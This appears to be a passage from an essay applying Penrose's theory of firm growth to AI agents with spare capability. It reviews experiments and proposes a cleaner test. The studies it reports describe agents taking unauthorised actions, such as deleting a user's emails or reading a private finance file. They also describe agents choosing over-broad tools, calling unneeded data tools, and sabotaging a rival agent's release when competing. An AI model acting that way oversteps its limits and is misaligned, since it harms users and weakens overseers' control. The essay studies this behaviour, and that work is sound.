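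Knowing that an agent might seek power may not help much in predicting what it will do next. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but notes that we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and the accounts agent isn't one of them.

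### Does the pressure come from the agent or from people?

When the bakery pays for a model by use, the model's unused ability to negotiate costs nothing, so the owner has no wasted money to recover. Under a flat monthly fee, extra work adds nothing to her bill, as with a salaried manager, so she has a reason to use the model more. The agent has that reason only if its objective includes what she pays.

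Extra work need not benefit anyone inside an AI agent, whereas a manager might earn a bonus or a promotion for it. But an agent also gives up nothing by working. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, whereas developers can design an agent's rewards so that it doesn't shirk. A much weaker motive than profit might therefore be enough to set an agent to work.

Somebody must also notice what the spare capability could be used for, as Chen and colleagues stress for firms. A manager with a free afternoon is still in the bakery and may hear that the pie shop is closing, but an agent that stops running when it has finished the accounts can't receive such news. This objection is strong for agents that people start and stop for each task, and weaker for those that run continuously or start whenever an email arrives.

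The owner may well be the one who notices the spare capability. She sees that the agent finished the accounts in four minutes and gives it the flour contract as well. The agent does more because it had capability to spare, even if it would never have gone beyond the accounts on its own.

The developer has an even better reason to look for new uses, because it has already paid to train a model with many abilities, and each additional use brings in revenue for little more than the cost of the computing. This situation is much closer to Penrose's idle manager than anything inside the agent is. A developer that lets outside programmers build products on its model is acting much as Hercules did when it advertised for uses of its cellulose gum. Penrose's theory applies here without being extended to AI, because the firm that expands is an ordinary one run by people.

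Competition could turn this outside pressure into a habit of the agents. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) imagines firms in which AI makes the decisions, and argues that their goals of growth and retained earnings would come from economic selection, not from their programmers. Something similar might happen among agents. Suppose half of all bakeries use an agent that stops after doing the accounts, and the other half use one that then looks for new customers and usually finds some. If a tenth of the owners with the first kind switch to the second each year, the share of agents that stop falls from 50% to about 17% in ten years. Most agents would then look for extra work, although no developer had decided that they should.

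An outside observer would find it hard to tell whether an AI agent with spare capability was expanding on its own or because of the people around it. One test would be to give the same instructions to agents with different amounts of spare capability and assign them nothing new. If those with more spare capability still took on more work, the agents themselves would be driving the expansion.

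## What do AI agents do with capability they do not need?

Several experiments designed for other purposes bear on expansion pressure. In some, the agents had no task, and in others they had more tools or permissions than their task required.

### Agents with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six large language models (LLMs) from four companies three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the software restarted the agent with its own last answer to continue from. The agent's only tools let it save notes and send messages to a human operator.

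The agents filled the time in all 18 runs. In seven, they set themselves projects. One devised a search method based on ants' trails, wrote a program to test it and, since it couldn't run the program, read through the code for mistakes. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the other seven, they wrote about their own nature.

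The agents had little choice but to find something to do. The prompt required them to "proactively choose what to explore", and they had no way to end the run. The software also warned an agent if its reflections became repetitive, although this rarely happened within ten cycles.

The differences between models are more informative, because every model had the same prompt and the same free time. The two OpenAI models chose projects in all six runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about its own nature in all three of its runs. Szeider thinks the models' training data and design are the likely causes. Spare time may have made these activities possible, but it doesn't explain why the models chose different ones.

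Filling time did not lead any of the agents to ask for more capabilities, even though some sent the operator about eight messages per run. But 18 runs are too few to rule out such requests. If agents asked for more in 15% of runs, a set of 18 would still contain no request about one time in twenty.

### Six agents that ran for twelve weeks

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, gave six agents internet access, lasting memories and a budget, and ran them for about twelve weeks. A timer woke each agent at intervals, so it could act even if nobody had written to it. The starting balance was $600, every use of the model cost money, and an agent that ran out would stop.

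The team counted a chat message as self-started if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. In the first weeks, almost all the agents' messages were replies. The software's standard prompt described the agent as a personal assistant with no goals of its own. It told the agent not to seek resources or preserve itself, and encouraged it to stay silent when it had nothing to do.

In late April the team removed the ban on independent goals and the habit of silence, and described the agents as artificial life in the real world. It also relabelled the two sides of the agents' records from "assistant" and "user" to "self" and "other", and merged each agent's separate conversations into one record. The number of messages the agents started themselves then rose steeply.

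These changes mainly affected what the agents read about themselves and did little to make the underlying models more capable. An assistant told to stay silent when idle will seem passive however capable it is. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new description from activity that might have emerged anyway.

The timer also affects the result because a message that an agent sends after a timed wake-up can count as self-started. But agents did not always act after waking. Early on, a five-minute timer woke one agent dozens of times a night, and the agent used most of its daily budget waking and going back to sleep. The team lengthened the interval and later let the agents set their own.

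No agent earned enough to support itself, so from 9 May the team provided $15 a day. With this limit, the agents sent fewer messages in total, but the share they started themselves stayed high. The budget apparently restricted how much the agents did, while the earlier changes had more to do with whether they waited for someone else to start.

One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music without being assigned to. Another published a book of its essays and sold a copy for $5. The music looks more like a use of spare capability than the book does, since the agents had to earn money to keep running.

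The agents also asked for new tools, and the team often built them. This is some evidence of agents acquiring resources, but the project was organised around their survival, which gave them an ordinary reason to ask. The team saw no agent seize resources or escalate harmfully. People controlled the money throughout and could stop any agent.

### How often do agents go beyond their instructions?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested agents that had work to do. They built 286 simulated tasks from 44 documented cases and, for each task, listed actions the user had not authorised. In one example, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some of them.

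Four models attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort, on three software frameworks for running agents. They took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and framework.

Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts, is the closest thing in this study to a change in spare capability. Overall, models overstepped at almost the same rate at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). But GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort than at low effort (13.9% against 17.0%), while Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more (19.6% against 16.2%). Extra thinking may help a model identify both the limits of its instructions and further things it could do, so these effects could cancel out. Reasoning effort is also an imperfect measure of spare capability, since a model may need the extra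 thinking for the task.

Every task also included something that made overstepping more likely, such as a vague instruction or an urgent item next to the one the user had asked about. The 19.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday work. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures like these (23.5%) than when a document contained malicious instructions (17.6%).

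The agents decided when to stop, and the software let them continue after the task was complete. But the overall rate combines what they did before and after completion. An agent that deletes emails while sorting them is still doing its task, unlike a manager who has finished the rota and has time to spare.

Overstepping was also about as common when agents failed the task (106 of 537 runs, or 19.7%) as when they completed it (19.1%). If surplus capability were the main cause, we would expect less overstepping from agents that couldn't finish. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort reached the 35-step limit in 22% of its runs, usually without completing the task. In one of them, it read a private finance file outside its workspace while looking for a sales target.

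Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The user's answers may have stopped them from overstepping, or more cautious agents may ask more questions. However, in 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked only after its first unauthorised action.

### Why do agents choose broader tools than they need?

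In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a choice of tools in 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could do the job.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, used an unnecessarily broad tool in 64.9% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in under 10%. Much of this happened because every narrow tool gave a temporary error the first time an agent tried it, while the broad tools worked at once. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but in 48 others it switched to one after a narrow tool had failed. An agent that switches for this reason is trying to complete its task, not looking for a use for the broad tool.

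Training also made a large difference. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to retry narrow tools before using broad ones, and its rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, while its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool use hardly changed. Training models to refuse harmful requests reduced the rate only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% in another. Prompting models to prefer narrow tools helped, but less once those tools had failed.

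*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates among ten leading models. In the first test, each model chose a "skill", a written guide to one kind of task, for each of 600 requests. The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the requests, mostly by choosing a skill with wider powers than necessary. In a second test of 1,543 requests, each model received a skill and selected tools for it. Between 43.8% and 61.2% of selections included a tool outside the smallest suitable set.

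Here the wording of the request mattered most. The models failed to choose a suitable skill 3.3% to 16.7% of the time when the request made the necessary scope clear, and 75.3% to 87.3% of the time when it hinted at a wider scope. The broader tools were also easier to use, because Li and colleagues designed them to need less information from the agent. The guides stated what each skill allowed, but the models often chose tools beyond those limits.

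Larger models, which might have more capability to spare, did not consistently fail more or less often in the skill test. GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (52.7% against 45.5%), while Claude Opus 4.7 failed less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (35.5% against 40.3%). These models also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spare capability.

Using a broader tool than a task requires isn't necessarily expansion in Penrose's sense. A person who uses a master key to fetch flour from a storeroom takes an unnecessary risk, but does nothing beyond the original task.

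### Do more tools lead to more activity?

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, came closest to varying the surplus alone. They gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, and counted the tools each model called beyond those the request required. A request for a bank balance, for example, requires one tool, but an agent might also fetch the user's card details and recent payments.

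On average, every model called more tools than necessary, from 1.18 for each tool needed (DeepSeek-v3) to 2.39 (DeepSeek-v4-Pro). People who reviewed 340 of the extra calls judged 71% unwanted and 12% wanted, and were neutral about the rest.

The team then kept the requests the same and increased the number of available tools from 4 to 48. The ratio rose to 1.97 with 24 tools and then levelled off, reaching 2.00 with 36. In a second experiment, with more tools from the same field and less precise requests, the ratio rose from 3.60 with 10 tools to 4.21 with 15 and did not change significantly at 20.

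At first sight this is expansion pressure, because the request stayed the same and the agents did more when they had more to use. But the team's own model explains it without any tendency to use up spare tools. It assumes that the agent estimates the probability *p* that a tool is necessary, and calls the tool if

*p* > *c*(extra) / (*c*(extra) + *c*(missed))

Here *c*(extra) is the penalty for an unnecessary tool call and *c*(missed) is the penalty for leaving out a necessary one. If leaving out a necessary call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the agent calls any tool that has more than a 10% chance of being necessary.

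Suppose the bakery's owner asks, "How are we doing this month?" The agent might put the chance that she wants the sales figures at 95%, unpaid invoices at 40%, wages at 15% and staff addresses at 1%. It looks up the first three. If it had tools only for sales and invoices, it would look up only those two. The agent does more here when it has more tools because it is unsure what the owner wants.

The effect of wording supports this explanation. Agents called almost no extra tools when requests were precise, and about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when requests were vague. They had just as many spare tools in both cases, so a tendency to use spare tools should have appeared with precise requests too.

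Penrose's argument about the low cost of spare services may still apply to this model, because a low *c*(extra) makes extra calls more attractive. The experiment didn't charge agents for calls, so it doesn't show how many they would have made if it had.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ratio levelled off because unrelated tools attract few calls, much as a baker's spare time is of little use in making shoes. But each field had only six tools, so in the main experiment any beyond those six came from other fields, and the ratio still rose until there were 24 tools. Either some of the tools from other fields seemed relevant or a longer list encouraged more calls.

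The wording of instructions also made a considerable difference. The average ratio was 1.72 without any added instruction. Telling agents to access only the minimum data reduced it to 1.18, but they then called only 86% of the tools they needed. Asking them to state the user's request before acting did not help (1.74). In a separate test on less precise requests, asking agents to justify each call raised the ratio from 2.28 to 2.42, while telling them to remove unjustified calls lowered it to 1.74.

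An exact list of permitted tools worked best, lowering the ratio to 0.96 while agents still called 95% of the necessary tools. Unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of extra tools on the list. This again looks like a use of slack, but naming particular tools for a request may also suggest that the user expects the agent to use them.

### Permissions that agents leave unused

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested whether having a permission is enough for agents to use it. In each simulated episode, two copies of a model were each told to finish one software release, but had permissions covering both. Kanchi kept the task and permissions fixed and varied whether the agents competed for reward, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent's release, and whether the prompt stated the effect of doing so.

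The table gives the number of episodes, out of 52 for each model, in which an agent interfered:

| Conditions | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not listed, with or without competition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, effect not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competition, effect not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
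| Listed, competition, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the necessary permission and tools in every episode but interfered only when the list included the action. Listing the action gave them no new ability but may have drawn their attention to one they already had. In Penrose's terms, the list may have brought the action into the agents' productive opportunity, and competition gave them a motive.

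These agents weren't idle either. The agent that started behind didn't finish its own release in any of the 1,247 episodes that Kanchi analysed. It had permissions it didn't need but was losing a race, so it resembles Cyert and March's firm with a problem more than Penrose's firm with a free manager.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes between them. Their stated reasons were mostly harm and fairness, and less often the limits of their assignment. The result is less certain than the total suggests, because each model had only 10 or 20 episodes per condition and Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was being tested.

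### What would a clean test on agents look like?

A clean test would keep the task and the prompt the same, change only the agent's surplus capability, and let the agent stop. The task would also need a clear end. The bakery's accounts would work if a program can check when they are complete and correct without telling the agent.

Suppose the accounts take 20 steps. Researchers could randomly give agents an allowance of 25, 100 or 400 steps, leaving 5, 80 or 380 to spare. An agent can respond to its allowance only if it knows about it, so every prompt should state the number, using the same wording. The prompt should also say that the software chose the number at random, because an agent with 400 steps might otherwise assume that the owner expects a long report.

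The number of further steps the agents take after finishing the accounts would help to distinguish several habits:

| What the agent does after the accounts are correct | 5 spare steps | 80 spare steps | 380 spare steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always adds one suggestion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes three checks | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses a fifth of what is left | 1 | 16 | 76 |
| Uses everything | 5 | 80 | 380 |

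Only the last two are expansion pressure. A test that gave every agent 25 steps could not distinguish an agent that always adds one suggestion from an agent that uses a fifth of its leftover steps.

The agent should be able to finish with a single command and without penalty, and nothing should restart it. A timer like OpenLife's could wake a separate group, to show how much activity comes from waking agents up. Every agent should have the same list of tools, because both Kanchi's experiment and OverAct suggest that a longer list can change behaviour by itself. Half the agents in each group could receive a vague request and the other half a precise one. If only the agents with vague requests did more when they had more steps, uncertainty about what the owner wanted would be part of the explanation.

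To imitate the time Penrose's managers gain by learning, researchers could keep the allowance at 100 steps and give some agents notes from earlier weeks that cut the accounts from 20 steps to 10. The notes should contain only quicker ways to do the accounts, because a remark about a café that pays late might prompt new work. Switching to a more capable model would be a worse way to create the surplus, because its training would also have given it different habits.

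Researchers should record separately whether agents recheck the accounts, start something new with the tools they have, or ask for more steps or wider access. In most of the oversteps in the studies of agents with tasks, the agents used access they already had, so these cases provide little evidence about whether agents try to acquire more. The test would need to give agents a working way to ask for more. If instrumental convergence drives their behavior, the agents with 25 steps should ask most often, and if expansion pressure does, those with 400 should start the most new work.

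To detect a small effect, such as a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of agents that start something new, the test would need about 700 runs in each of its two groups. This is feasible, since OverAct included about 130,000 runs.
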